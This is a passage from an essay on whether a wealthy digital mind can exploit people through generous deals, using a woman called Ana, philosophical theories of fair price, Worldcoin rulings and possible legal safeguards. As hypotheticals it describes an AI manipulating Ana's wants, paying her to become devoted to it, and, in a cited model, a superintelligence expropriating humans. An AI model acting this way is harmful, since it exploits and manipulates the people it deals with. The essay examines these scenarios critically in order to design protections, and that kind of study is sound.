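The mind would also be a poor judge of which refusals are mistakes. Refusals based on a false belief, a sensible suspicion or a principle can look the same from outside, as they did in Homa Bay, and the mind gains whenever it treats a refusal as an error. Ana can often correct a mistaken refusal about the land or the trial later, if the mind leaves the offer open and she learns more, but she couldn't go back if the mind overrode her refusal and changed what she wanted.

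## Can a digital mind exploit someone it makes rich?

Suppose Ana agrees to sell her plot of land to a digital mind. Nobody has threatened or misled her, she has thought it over, and the sale makes her far richer. The digital mind might still have treated her unfairly by keeping too much of the gain from the trade.

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. It often harms its victims, as slavery does, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives an example in which it doesn't. A hiker lost in the desert pays a seller $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker would have died without it, so both are better off, yet the seller seems to have exploited the hiker.

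### Gains measured against a fair price

In his 1996 book *Exploitation*, Alan Wertheimer compares what the victim gets with what they would have got at a fair price, not with what they would have had without any deal. If a fair price for the water was $2, the hiker has lost $998 to the seller, despite gaining overall. Similarly, the mind could make Ana richer and still pay her too little.

For Wertheimer, a fair price is one that a competitive market would set, the price "an informed and unpressured seller would receive from an informed and unpressured buyer" (quoted in Kuyumcuoğlu, *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor*, 2023). The market can be hypothetical. Richard explains this in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (2021) with Wertheimer's case of Joe, a motorist stuck in a snowstorm who would pay up to 100 coins for a tow. Jane would tow him for 50 but is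 about to ask for 100 when Ann, who would also do it for 50, drives up. They undercut each other until the price reaches 50, and neither can take unfair advantage of Joe. If Ann had stayed at home, 50 would still have been the fair price, and Jane would have exploited Joe by charging 100.

The idea is much older than Wertheimer. In 1695, John Locke thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near-famine than in Ostend, because that was the going rate in Dunkirk. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally cost £100, because the seller would be basing the price on one buyer's desperation.

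A mind that can predict people's lowest prices could pay thousands of sellers the least they would accept. Suppose it needs 1,000 people for its trial. The 1,000 willing to join for the least money have lowest prices spread evenly from $1 million to $3 million, and Ana's is the highest. A market would pay them all about $3 million, for a total of $3 billion. If the mind instead pays each person their lowest price, it spends about $2 billion. Ana gets the market price, but the others get up to $2 million less. On Wertheimer's theory, the mind exploits them, although it makes every one of them a millionaire. Poorer people would probably have lower prices, so they would lose the most.

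### Ana's plot

Suppose Ana would sell her plot for $50,000 or more, and the plot is worth $10.05 million to the mind. These are their reservation prices, and the $10 million difference is the surplus. Any price in between leaves both better off.

If the owners of many similar plots nearby would also sell for about $50,000, the competitive price is close to $50,000. An offer of $60,000 is then generous, even though the mind keeps $9.99 million of the surplus. This seems right, though it may sound hard on Ana. If she refused, the mind could buy a neighbour's plot for $50,000, so very little of its gain depends on getting hers.

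The theory works much less well if hers is the only plot that will do, perhaps because an undersea cable can't come ashore anywhere else. Kuyumcuoğlu describes a similar problem with a porcelain collector who needs one last piece. The shopkeeper finds out and raises the price, and the collector pays. This looks like overcharging, but there is no competitive price to compare it with, because a competitive market needs many buyers and sellers. If many shops had the piece, it wouldn't be rare, and the collector might not want it.

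With Ana's plot, the answer depends on whether we imagine more plots or more buyers. The price would fall towards $50,000 if there were many identical plots, but rise towards $10.05 million if there were many minds that each wanted her plot as badly as this one does. Wertheimer's theory gives no clear reason to imagine one rather than the other, so we can't use it to judge whether $60,000, or even $1 million, is fair.

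Kuyumcuoğlu reports Jeremy Snyder's objection that a competitive wage might be fair by this standard and still not cover a worker's basic needs. If a billion poor people were competing to join the trial, the going rate might be a few thousand dollars. Wertheimer can reply that such a world is unjust in some other way, perhaps in how wealth is distributed, and that not every injustice is exploitation.

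A fair price may still reflect some advantages in knowledge or need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that professors earn a living by knowing more than their students, and that someone who forgot their lunch can't complain about having to buy a sandwich. If the mind spent years working out where cables could come ashore, it may deserve some reward for that knowledge. It would have less justification for offering Ana a lower price because it knew she was behind on her bills.

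### How two sides might split the surplus

If the market doesn't determine a fair price, perhaps a fair price divides the surplus equally. At a price of $5.05 million, Ana and the mind would each gain $5 million. But equal division gives odd results in the desert case. Suppose the hiker values staying alive at $1 million and the water costs the seller almost nothing. At $1,000 a bottle, the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus. By this test, the hiker would be exploiting the seller, and a fair price would be about $500,000.

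The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950, now called the Nash bargaining solution. It chooses the deal that gives the largest product when the two sides' gains in utility are multiplied together. Each side's gain is how much more it values the deal than having no deal.

Suppose someone will sell a phone for at least $100 and a buyer will pay up to $200, and each values every dollar equally. At $150, each gains $50, and the product of their gains is 2,500. At $140, the seller gains $40 and the buyer gains $60, so the product is only 2,400. The product is highest at $150, so the Nash bargaining solution splits the surplus equally.

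It doesn't do so when one side is much poorer. Assume that every dollar is worth the same to the mind, while the value of wealth to Ana rises with its logarithm, as in the earlier calculation about risk. She starts with $100,000, including the plot. If she gets *x* dollars of the surplus, the product is

ln(1 + *x*/100,000) × (10,000,000 − *x*)

| Ana's part of the surplus | Her gain in utility | The mind's gain | Product, in millions |
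|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2.40 | $9 million | 21.6 |
| $2.3 million | 3.18 | $7.7 million | 24.5 |
| $3 million | 3.43 | $7 million | 24.0 |
| $5 million | 3.93 | $5 million | 19.7 |

The product is largest when Ana gets about $2.3 million, so the price is about $2.36 million. Her first million would change her life and her fifth would hardly matter, while the mind values each million equally. She would be much more upset than the mind if the talks failed, so she has good reason to settle for less than half.

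If Ana had started with only $1,000, she would have got about $1.2 million of the same surplus. With $10 million, she would have got about $4.5 million, and a billionaire would have got almost exactly $5 million. Being poor lowers Ana's share, although the land is just as useful to the mind whoever owns it.

The Nash solution is more convincing as an account of what rational bargainers would agree to than of what is fair. Wertheimer noticed that bargaining reflects what the parties bring to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who sells her phone cheaply because burglars have emptied her hotel room. The burglary lowers the minimum price she will accept, which lowers the Nash price.

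Richard Arneson's theory of exploitation tends to support the opposite conclusion. Kuyumcuoğlu explains that, for Arneson, the best division gives more weight to a benefit the more it improves someone's life, the worse off that person would otherwise be over their lifetime, and the more they deserve it. If Ana is poor, she should probably get nearly all of the $10 million. But the mind might be one of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, able to turn each dollar into far more well-being than she can. The size of the benefit would then favour the mind, while Ana's being worse off would favour her, and it isn't clear which should count for more.

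### One rich mind or several

A lone buyer that knows the lowest price Ana would accept for her plot can make a final offer of $50,001. She would have less need of a theory of fairness if a second mind also wanted the plot. If the second mind values it at $8 million, the first has to outbid it, so the price rises to at least $8 million. If both value it at $10.05 million, bidding could give Ana almost the whole surplus, even if neither mind cares about her.

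*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) compares a world of rival superintelligences with a world ruled by one. It models theft rather than prices, in a scenario in which a superintelligence cares nothing for humans and is too strong for any government to punish. The superintelligence can take everything people produce, or only part, leaving them enough that they stay. If it takes everything, people flee to a rival that takes less.

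The superintelligence gets *S* in the first period if it takes everything, and a smaller amount *s* in each later period, after people have fled. If it holds back, it gets *T* every period, where *T* lies between *S* and *s*. It therefore holds back if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values next period's takings compared with this period's. If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, it holds back as long as δ is at least one half.

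A single superintelligence needn't worry about people leaving, but people it has robbed of everything have little reason to keep producing. So the same condition applies, and a patient ruler taxes people instead of ruining them. Thompson thinks people would do worse under a single ruler than under rivals, though still better than if the ruler took everything. Because the condition has the same form in both cases, the advantage of having rivals depends on how much less they would take, which is an unexplained assumption of the model.

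In both worlds, Thompson's superintelligence never pays for anything, because taking is always cheaper. Ana's bargain makes sense only if courts or something else can stop the mind from seizing her land. Even then, the argument about patience doesn't help her much. A buyer that wants people's work year after year has a reason to keep them healthy and willing, but Ana will sell her plot only once. Rival bidders would help her, unless they agreed not to bid against each other.

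### Other accounts of what makes exploitation wrong

Some philosophers think the price matters less than how the seller came to accept it. Hillel Steiner traces exploitation to an earlier injustice, and in *Exploitation Takes Time* he distinguishes it from robbery. A robber takes something the victim owns, while exploited people have no ownership right to what their exploiters gain from them. They get less than they would have without the earlier injustice.

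Suppose a second mind would have bid $8 million for Ana's plot, but somebody illegally kept it out of the sale, and Ana accepts $2 million from the first. On Steiner's account, the first mind exploits her even if it had nothing to do with the crime. She never owned the other $6 million, but she would have received it if the second mind had been allowed to bid. If there was no injustice, a price of $50,001 isn't exploitative, however poor she is.

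Matt Zwolinski objects with two examples. A rescuer who demands everything a stranded person owns is exploiting that person, even if they are stranded only because they planned the trip badly. A builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down exploits nobody. Both examples seem right, and they suggest that a past injustice is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation.

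Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, defends a narrower version, in which the past injustice must have weakened the victim's bargaining position and the exploiter must knowingly gain from this. That would excuse a human buyer who knew nothing about Ana's history, but a digital mind that could predict her lowest price would probably know why it was so low.

For Ruth Sample, exploiting someone means profiting from them in a way that fails to respect their value. Kuyumcuoğlu lists three ways of doing this:

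- neglecting what the person needs to live well;
- taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered;
- buying and selling something about them that shouldn't be for sale.

A mind that pays Ana $10 million for the plot has hardly neglected her needs. The third kind of disrespect is more relevant to the permanent change in what she wants. If a person's deepest wishes shouldn't be for sale, a higher price doesn't remove the disrespect. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sample later accepted that buying such a thing isn't exploitation by itself, and that such sales typically happen because the seller is already vulnerable. Wertheimer also gave the counterexample of a sex worker who regards herself as a professional and her client as rather pathetic, and he doubted that the client exploits her. If Ana is financially comfortable, she might see a mind that pays her $10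 million to stop liking jazz in a similar way.

According to Valdman's *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009), the deepest wrong is extracting excessive benefits from people who can't, or can't reasonably, refuse. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) show why both conditions matter with the example of a desert café. Thirsty hikers can hardly walk past it, but it doesn't exploit them because it charges about what people pay for water elsewhere.

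Valdman's condition makes better sense if whether Ana can reasonably refuse depends on what she would be left with afterwards, as in Olsaretti's test of voluntariness, and not on the size of the offer. If $10 million were simply too much money to refuse reasonably, the mind could move closer to exploiting Ana by paying her more. On this reading, Ana can reasonably refuse at any price if she is comfortable, but not if she is destitute. Even if the mind makes billions from comfortable Ana's land, it doesn't exploit her, because she could have held out for more.

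Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation without requiring unfairness. On his view, one person exploits another by using power over them for self-enrichment, where the victim complies because of that power. If the mind owned every road to Ana's land and she sold because she knew it could make her life there impossible, it would be exploiting her even if it paid her $10 million.

Arneson objects that using somebody's vulnerability seems harmless when the terms are fair. The only surgeon in town who can treat a cancer patient has great power over the patient, but if the surgeon charges less than a fair price, it is hard to see any exploitation. Vrousalis's view is more convincing in the case of the roads, but there the mind seems to be threatening Ana, and we could object to that without calling it exploitation.

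### Can an unfair deal be worse than no deal?

All these theories face a difficulty that Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, states it with three conditions. Exploiting someone can't be morally worse than having nothing to do with them if the deal benefits both sides, is voluntary, and harms nobody else. Applied to Ana, the argument runs like this:

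1. The mind does nothing wrong if it makes no deal with Ana.
2. Buying her plot at an unfair price, with her agreement and to the benefit of both, is no worse than making no deal.
3. If one act is no worse than another, and the other is permissible, then the first is permissible too.
4. So the mind may buy her plot at an unfair price.

*Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) describes this conflict as the main reason philosophers find mutually beneficial exploitation so puzzling. The conflict also affects whom people blame in practice. They often condemn traders who sell generators at inflated prices after a hurricane, but seldom those who stay home and sell nothing.

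Someone who wants to reject the conclusion could challenge the first premise by arguing that making no deal is worse than we thought. Ferguson (2013) points out that an unfair deal can be better than no deal and still be wrong, if making no deal is also wrong. It is plausible that making no deal is wrong when Ana is destitute and the mind could help her for a billionth of its wealth. This is much less plausible when she is comfortable, since nobody is normally obliged to buy land from a stranger.

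Suppose the first premise is true but exploitation is still wrong. In *The Exploitation Problem*, Horton (2019) asks whether we should then leave people to suffer when the alternative is to exploit them. For example, a buyer who would pay a poor person an unfairly low price, but not a fair one, would then do better morally by walking away, even though the poor person would be worse off. This conclusion is hard to accept, but Horton thinks avoiding it seems to require a surprisingly demanding view of morality.

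Horton compares this with a puzzle about giving to charity. It seems wrong to choose a wasteful charity over an effective one, yet it may be permissible to give nothing, which does less good than either. Horton denies that the two puzzles have the same solution, but Muñoz proposes a shared one in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* (2021).

At $60,000, Ana gets $10,000 of the surplus. Raising the price to the Nash figure would cost the mind another $2.3 million, less than a four-millionth of its fortune. A struggling factory may have to choose between paying low wages and closing, but this mind can always afford a fairer price. So it can't excuse an unfair offer by pointing out that Ana is better off with it than with no deal.

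Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues against inferring "permissible" from "no worse", and denies that only benefits and consent matter. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five others may produce a better result and still act wrongly. Similarly, an unfair sale might leave Ana better off than no sale and still wrong her.

But it seems strange that the mind could wrong Ana by giving her something when it was free to give her nothing. Faraci agrees that some rules of this kind would be bizarre, such as a rule that nobody has to give to charity but anyone who does must give 10% of their income. If generosity is optional, it is hard to see why a small gift should create a duty to make a bigger one. A sale is different because the buyer isn't just being generous. The mind and Ana's deal creates a surplus that did not exist before, and the mind keeps more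 than its fair share of it.

Wertheimer rejected the nonworseness claim too. He thought a husband who leaves nearly all the housework to his wife should compare the marriage with a fair one, not with staying single. Marriage creates duties that strangers don't have, so it isn't a perfect model for a land sale. But the example does show that someone who is free to stay out of a relationship can still act wrongly within it.

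Ferguson has suggested weakening the claim so that, of all the prices that would benefit both Ana and the mind, at least one must be morally better than no deal, but it needn't be the unfair one. This keeps the idea that trade is good without implying that every trade is. It also means that an unfair sale may be morally worse than no sale, which is uncomfortable if Ana badly needs the money.

Faraci's distinction between the mind's choices and other people's helps with that discomfort. The mind can choose a fair price, an unfair price or no deal. A government might only be able to allow the unfair sale or stop it. The government could then be right to allow the sale, because stopping it would cost Ana money she needs, even though the mind is wrong to offer so little. Most of the nonworseness claim's intuitive appeal seems to come from outsiders' reluctance to interfere, and Faraci shows that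 we can share that reluctance without excusing the mind.

### Can Ana agree to an unfair price?

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, makes a newer argument that would excuse the mind even if its price is unfair. Ferguson accepts that an unfair price is wrong unless something overrides the wrong, and argues that valid consent does. With consent, taking someone's property can be borrowing rather than theft, and punching someone can be boxing rather than assault. If Ana can permit those acts, it would be surprising if she couldn't permit a low price.

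Ferguson defends this with the two main theories of what rights are. According to the will theory, having a right means being able to insist on it or waive it, so Ana can waive a right to a fair price. According to the interest theory, rights protect people's interests, which might include Ana's interest in being unable to sell too cheaply. But a fair sale serves her interests better than an unfair one, and an unfair sale serves them better than none. If her interests were strong enough to forbid the unfair sale, they should also forbid the mind from ignoring her. Few people think the mind must buy her land, so Ferguson concludes that she has no unwaivable right to a fair price under the interest theory either.

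Everyday practice supports Ferguson. Adults are allowed to buy lottery tickets and tobacco, which tend to leave them worse off, and to give their property away. If Ana is allowed to give her plot to the mind, it is hard to see why she should not be allowed to sell it for $60,000.

Faraci had already answered a similar argument about sweatshop workers with an example about debt. If someone owes you $100 and offers $50, and you take it because you can't get the rest, you still have a right to the other $50. That seems correct, but you had a right to the full $100 before the offer, and Ana had no prior right to any of the mind's money. Her case is like the debt only if the mind owes her a fair price, which is the point in dispute.

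Ferguson's argument seems strong when Ana is comfortable and knows roughly what the land is worth to the mind. She might accept $60,000 because she wants a quick sale and doesn't care about the rest. The argument is weaker if she has no idea that the plot is worth $10.05 million to anyone. Her consent to the sale may well be valid, since ordinary buyers needn't reveal how much they would pay, but it would be odd to say that she knowingly gave up a share of a surplus she didn't know existed.

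Ferguson also recognises that the argument doesn't cover consent that fraud or coercion has made invalid, and that some rights may be impossible to waive. Ferguson mentions Terrance McConnell, who includes a right of conscience among these. Selling land clearly doesn't involve that right, but a permanent change in what Ana wants might, if it altered what she could object to on grounds of conscience.

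### When the price is lavish

A price of $10 million is enormous to Ana, but her share of the surplus depends on how much the land is worth to the mind. In both cases in the table, her plot is unique and the mind pays $10 million. If the land is worth $10.05 million to the mind, she gets 99.5% of the surplus and the mind gains $50,000. If it is worth $5 billion, she gets about 0.2%, while the Nash solution would give her about $520 million.

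| Account | Worth $10.05 million to the mind | Worth $5 billion to the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer | At most $50,000 too low | No clear fair price |
| Nash solution, used as a test of fairness | More than fair | Far too low |
| Arneson | At most slightly too low | Probably far too low |
| Steiner | At most $50,000 too low, and only because of an earlier injustice | Exploitative if an earlier injustice lowered the price |
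| Sample | Exploitative only if the mind profits from an injustice to her | The same |
| Valdman | Not exploitative, since the mind gains so little | Exploitative if she can't reasonably refuse |
| Vrousalis | Exploitative if the mind profits by using its power over her | The same |
| Ferguson on consent | No wrong if her consent is valid | No wrong if her consent is valid |

If the mind hands over nearly the whole surplus, theories about fair shares give almost no grounds for condemning the deal. Only theories that consider more than how the surplus is divided, such as Vrousalis's and Sample's, can still support a strong objection. If the mind keeps billions, Arneson's theory and the Nash test can give grounds for condemning even a price that would make almost anyone rich. Valdman's theory can too if Ana is destitute.

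Ana can still be treated unfairly, even if it is hard to feel sorry for someone who has just received $10 million. Two rich people can cheat each other over a yacht, and Ana could do a great deal with another $510 million. But her wealth makes the unfairness matter less, because an underpaid labourer may go hungry, while Ana at worst ends up rich rather than extremely rich.

The permanent change in her wants is harder to price, because she may later give back what she gained. Suppose the mind pays Ana $10 million to become devoted to it. The change is worth only $1 million to the mind, so the price looks very generous. A week later, Ana gladly gives back the $10 million and adds her plot of land. Nobody has broken a promise, and each step looks acceptable on its own, since the first deal overpaid Ana and she chose to make the gifts. Taken together, though, the transactions give the mind her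 loyalty and her land for nothing, and Ana loses whatever she might have bought with the money.

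## How could generous offers be kept open while consent is protected?

Making the mind pay Ana more is the obvious way to stop it from exploiting her, but this conflicts with the obvious way to stop money from clouding her judgement, which is to make it pay her less. Research ethicists have met the same conflict in clinical trials that sponsors from rich countries run in poor ones.

Ballantyne (2008), in *Benefits to research subjects in international trials*, starts from the view that at least some sponsors of these trials exploit participants by giving them less than a fair share of the benefits. That is a reason to offer participants more, but critics say larger benefits would be an undue inducement. Ballantyne agrees that undue inducement is a legitimate worry, but thinks it can justify withholding a fair share only if there is enough evidence that larger benefits distort people's decisions.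 The few studies available suggested that payment neither distorted people's behaviour nor kept them from recognising risks, so Ballantyne concludes that sponsors should prioritise preventing exploitation and offer more.

Later experiments mostly support Ballantyne about modest payments, but Ana could still face the conflict. Suppose $10 million is a fair price for the trial, but the prospect of that much money makes her mistake a 60% chance of ruin for a 40% one, so she accepts a deal she should refuse. If the mind had offered an unfairly low $100,000, she would have judged the odds correctly and refused.

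Generous offers don't conflict with protecting consent if the deal carries no serious risk. *Resuscitating undue inducement* (2008), a blog post about Ballantyne's article, gives the example of a researcher who offers a poor farmer in Zimbabwe a Mercedes for answering a household survey. That researcher would be stupid, or a kind of Robin Hood, but not manipulative. The deal for comfortable Ana's plot is similar because it also carries no serious risk.

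Cutting the payment also doesn't help if the problem is, as Millum and Garnett argue, that a desperate person is at the mind's mercy whatever it pays. They suggest that researchers could recruit people who have acceptable alternatives or who share the aims of the research, or could pay participants enough to make up for being at the researchers' mercy. Recruiting only people with alternatives keeps the money from those who need it most. Paying more also reduces exploitation.

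The mind could sometimes give Ana a fair share without the full amount influencing her decision. It might offer her $3 million for the trial, then give her another $7 million when it ends. A bonus she never expected can't have persuaded her to join, though this would stop working once people heard about such bonuses and began to expect them.

### Tokens for iris scans

Regulators and judges have already had to decide whether people can freely consent to something a technology company pays them to do. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to give them a digital identity, and has rewarded many of them with cryptocurrency tokens. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. According to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025), the company said it used the scans to train systems that check the identities of website users, and hoped to sell the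 technology.

In January 2025, Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) ordered the company to stop paying Brazilians for scans. *Paying for Iris Scans* (Sherman, 2025) quotes its view that payment "may interfere with the free expression of the will of individuals". The authority's board rejected an appeal in February. In a later opinion for the board, *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, Sabbat (2025) quotes another director, Miriam Wimmer. Brazilian law requires consent to be free and informed. Wimmer argued that money was often people's main or only reason for agreeing, and that they gave little thought to the risks or even to what the scan was for. Many seemed not to know that the company was creating a global digital identity. She thought that greater economic pressure put people's freedom to decide in more danger, and that a wide gap in wealth and power between them and the company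 made this worse. On this view, Ana's poverty and the mind's fortune would matter at least as much as the size of the payment.

The company then tried to separate the payment from the scan. In March it proposed that its staff stop discussing the tokens and that users install a separate app to claim them. It also wanted to rely on fraud prevention instead of consent as its legal basis for handling the data. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, rejected both ideas. People would still be getting the payments that the authority had told the company to end, and the company itself had said that consent was the legal basis that protected people best. Miola set a fine of 50,000 reais a day if the company went ahead.

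In May the company suggested rewarding people when friends they invited were scanned, rather than paying them for their own scans. The authority's inspectors thought this removed the link between payment and consent. Sabbat disagreed, because the money would still depend on new scans. On 6 August 2025 the board upheld the ban, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. These orders were precautionary, and Miola had left open whether the authority would find the original consent valid.

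The authority banned only the payments, so the company could still scan anyone who agreed to it without pay. The order makes more sense as a way to find out who really wants a World ID than as a way to protect people from the scan itself. If scanning is dangerous, unpaid volunteers face the same danger, and if it is safe, the ban mainly costs poor people some money.

Kenya's High Court went further in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), where Justice Roselyne Aburili held that Kenyans' consent to the scans was neither free, specific nor informed. The tokens were worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. More than 350,000 people signed up within a week of the launch, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT at Strathmore University. The company maintained that people took part voluntarily and knew what they were agreeing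 to.

Aburili reasoned that vulnerable people who didn't know their rights could see the tokens as an "irresistible incentive", and that people might feel they had to agree to get the reward. The second point is true of any payment, including an ordinary wage, so it can't show by itself that consent is invalid. The judge had better evidence in how the company signed people up. The company gave them vague information, and Orb operators often installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. When an operator accepts the terms for a user, the size of the payment hardly matters to whether the user consented.

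The court ordered the company to delete the data within seven days. It also barred the company from collecting more without a proper assessment of the risks to people's data, or by using its cryptocurrency to induce consent. The Katiba Institute, one of the groups that brought the case, has since welcomed the deletion of the data under the data protection commissioner's supervision.

### What contract law would make of $10 million

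A court would judge the sale of Ana's land under ordinary contract law, not under the special conditions that data-protection law sets on consent. It would ask whether she could escape the contract on grounds of duress, undue influence or unconscionability. The details vary between countries, but American law is a fair guide.

Duress requires an improper threat that leaves the victim no reasonable alternative, which is close to Wertheimer's account of coercion. Ana could claim duress only if the mind did more than offer her money, for instance by withholding something it already owed her.

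Undue influence has a narrower meaning in contract law than in research ethics. It is unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the other person, or whom that person has good reason to trust to look after their interests. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a schoolteacher had just been arrested and had not slept for about 40 hours when two school officials came to his flat and pressed him to resign at once. A California appeal court held that he had a case for undue influence, though not for duress. The warning signs it listed include an unusual time or place, a demand to finish immediately and the absence of independent advisers. Such signs would count against a digital mind that got Ana to sign at two in the morning after her father's funeral, even if it paid her $40 million.

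A contract is unconscionable, roughly, if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. American courts usually look for both. Ana is destitute and may have had no meaningful choice, but it would be hard to persuade a judge that a hundred times the market price is unreasonably low. Even if the plot is worth $5 billion to the mind, a judge would probably compare the price with what similar land sells for. But a judge might find the terms for changing her wants harsh whatever the price.

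So a lavish price without a threat isn't duress, and courts usually won't find it unconscionable, because the terms look generous. Ana could still claim undue influence, but only if the mind persuaded her unfairly. All three doctrines also depend on somebody going to court afterwards. A judge can return Ana's plot to her and the money to the mind, but can't undo a permanent change in what she wants.

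### Protecting Ana before she agrees

Laws and institutions could instead protect people before they accept. The main proposals answer different complaints:

| Remedy | Complaint it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional income | Ana can't afford to refuse | Very high taxes |
| Independent review of risk | Money tempts her into serious harm | She loses some gambles worth taking |
| Waiting period and right to withdraw | She agrees in a weak moment | Delay and uncertainty |
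| Payment whatever she answers | Money decides for her | The mind also pays people who refuse |
| Cap on price | Large sums cloud her judgement | She gets less of the surplus |
| Limits on AI persuasion | The mind engineers her "yes" | Less free speech |
| Ban on some purchases | The deal harms others or nobody can undo it | People who would gain lose the deal |

### An income she keeps if she refuses

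If destitute Ana had enough income to live on, she would have an acceptable alternative to all three of the mind's requests. She would also be in a better bargaining position, since she would no longer have to take whatever price kept her alive. The income would have to be unconditional, because a welfare office that stopped it when she refused $10 million for her plot would be pushing her to sell.

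Ana is financially comfortable and can already afford to refuse, so an income would help her less. She could still misjudge the trial or be unable to resist a payment for changing what she wants.

It would also be expensive. Paying $10,000 a year to eight billion people would cost $80 trillion a year, eight times the mind's entire fortune, so governments would have to tax a much larger economy. Bostrom and Shulman add that if digital minds can copy themselves cheaply and each copy also gets an income, no universal safety net will last long without limits on copying. Taxpayers might object, but Ana could hardly call the payments paternalistic, because they take no choice away from her.

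### Checking the risk and ignoring the price

Emanuel argued that if a board has found a trial reasonable without counting the money, no payment can make joining it a mistake. Boards could therefore concentrate on the risks without limiting payments, so this remedy leaves more room for generous offers than most.

A board can also review each part of a deal separately. Millum and Garnett imagine a researcher who adds a liver biopsy to a study just in case it reveals something interesting. Participants might still benefit overall, but the extra risk would be wrong because it serves so little purpose. With $10 million on offer, the mind could add many pointless dangers and still leave Ana better off on balance, but a board could remove each of them.

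This remedy suits the trial much better than the plot or the change in what she wants. Governments could pay the reviewers and choose them at random to keep them independent of the mind.

Someone who wants to take a large risk for a large sum could fairly call the board paternalistic. The best reply is that Ana can't check the mind's figures herself, so the board is protecting her from false odds, not from her own values. That reply fails once independent experts have confirmed the odds and she has shown that she understands them. The law could then let her accept a risk that the board would otherwise reject, though more people would get hurt as a result.

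### Time to think and a way out

Suppose the law made Ana wait 30 days after the mind's final offer, and barred the mind from contacting her or raising its bid during that time. Her signature after the funeral would have no effect unless she still wanted the deal a month later. At 3% interest, the delay would cost her about $25,000 on $10 million, which she could easily bear if she were comfortable. If she were destitute, she might need food before the month ended, so she would need an income or an advance that she could keep even if she refused the deal.

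The law could also give her a few weeks after selling the plot to return the money and take back the land. That would delay the mind's plans, but it is a small burden for such a rich buyer.

She should be able to leave the trial at any time. That is easier if the mind pays her about $833,000 a month instead of everything at the end, because if she left after eleven months she would lose only the last payment. The mind takes the risk that the results will be useless because too many people leave.

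A right to withdraw is useless after a permanent change. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds could keep saved copies of their earlier selves, which would see how a modification turned out and then approve or veto it. Ana has no saved copy, so the nearest equivalent may be a trial version of the change that wears off after a month. She could then decide with her old wants and some memory of the new ones. The trial has to end automatically, because while it lasts she may want to keep the change. This assumes that the digital mind can make a temporary version after which her old wants fully return, which may be impossible.

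Making someone wait is mildly paternalistic. But the delay tests whether Ana's decision lasts, and she gets the deal if she still wants it after a month.

### Paying her whatever she answers

If the mind paid Ana $10 million whether she said yes or no, the money would give her no incentive to say yes. This would rarely work for buying land, since few owners would hand over a plot for nothing extra. It makes more sense for the trial, which some people would join because they were curious or cared about the research.

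It would be costly even for the mind. Suppose the mind needs 1,000 participants and one person in 20 would join without a reward. It would have to pay 20,000 people, at a total cost of $200 billion instead of $10 billion. Most buyers would give up on the trial, and then nobody would get anything. The money might also still put some pressure on Ana, because she could feel that she owed the mind a favour.

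This would be a good test for the change in her wants, though. If she already has the $10 million and still asks for the change, she probably wants it for its own sake. A cheaper version is to pay her to consider the offer, say $20,000 for a month of thinking it over with an independent adviser, and let her keep the money whatever she decides. That would also make up for some of the burden of having to choose.

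The Brazilian case is a reason to be wary of imitations. Sending a payment through a different app doesn't make it independent of the person's answer, and paying people to recruit their friends may move the pressure to the friends.

### Capping the price

*Resuscitating undue inducement* describes ethics committees that seriously debated whether paying someone $5 in a distant country would undermine that person's agency, and whether $2 would be better. It also reports that investigators in central Africa muttered that such worries were really about saving money.

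A cap would save the mind money. If it needed 1,000 people for its trial and the law limited payments to $5,000 each, it would spend $5 million instead of $10 billion. Ana would probably stay at home if she were comfortable, but if she were destitute she might still join, facing the same danger for one two-thousandth of the money. In the case of the plot, a cap near the market price would give the mind almost all the surplus without protecting Ana from anything.

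A cap would be easier to defend if people still misjudged high-priced deals with good advice and plenty of time. Nobody has shown that they do, and Ambuehl's experiments are evidence against it at the stakes he could test. Without such proof, a cap is paternalistic towards people who may be judging well. A cap might be easier to justify on payments for changing what Ana wants, but if the change is dangerous at $10 million, it is hard to see why she should be able to sell it for $5,000.

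A minimum price would do more to limit exploitation. If the law forbade selling cable sites for less than $2 million, Ana would have the bargaining advantage that Schelling's buyer got from his bet. But a mind that valued her plot at only $1.5 million would buy nothing, and she would lose a sale she wanted. Lawmakers would also need some view of what price is fair to set the minimum.

### Limits on persuasion

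A mind that understands people well may not need a huge payment to get a "yes". Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and they call for stronger standards of informed consent but don't spell them out. For the trial, one reasonable standard would be that Ana can explain the deal and its main risks in her own words to someone the mind doesn't pay. For the plot, confirming that the money is real might be enough. A strict test would shut out people who find such deals hard to understand, even if some of them would have gained.

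Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting people's exposure to extreme AI persuasion. People might deal with such systems only through special interfaces, or with the help of a guardian AI that checks what the other AI tells them. Society might restrict the most persuasive systems altogether until it has better defences. The proposal also covers surroundings that an AI has significantly altered, so a guardian could have noticed when the mind spent two years filling Ana's entertainment with yachts. This protection matters most for the change in her wants, because the mind could make her eager for the change before mentioning any money.

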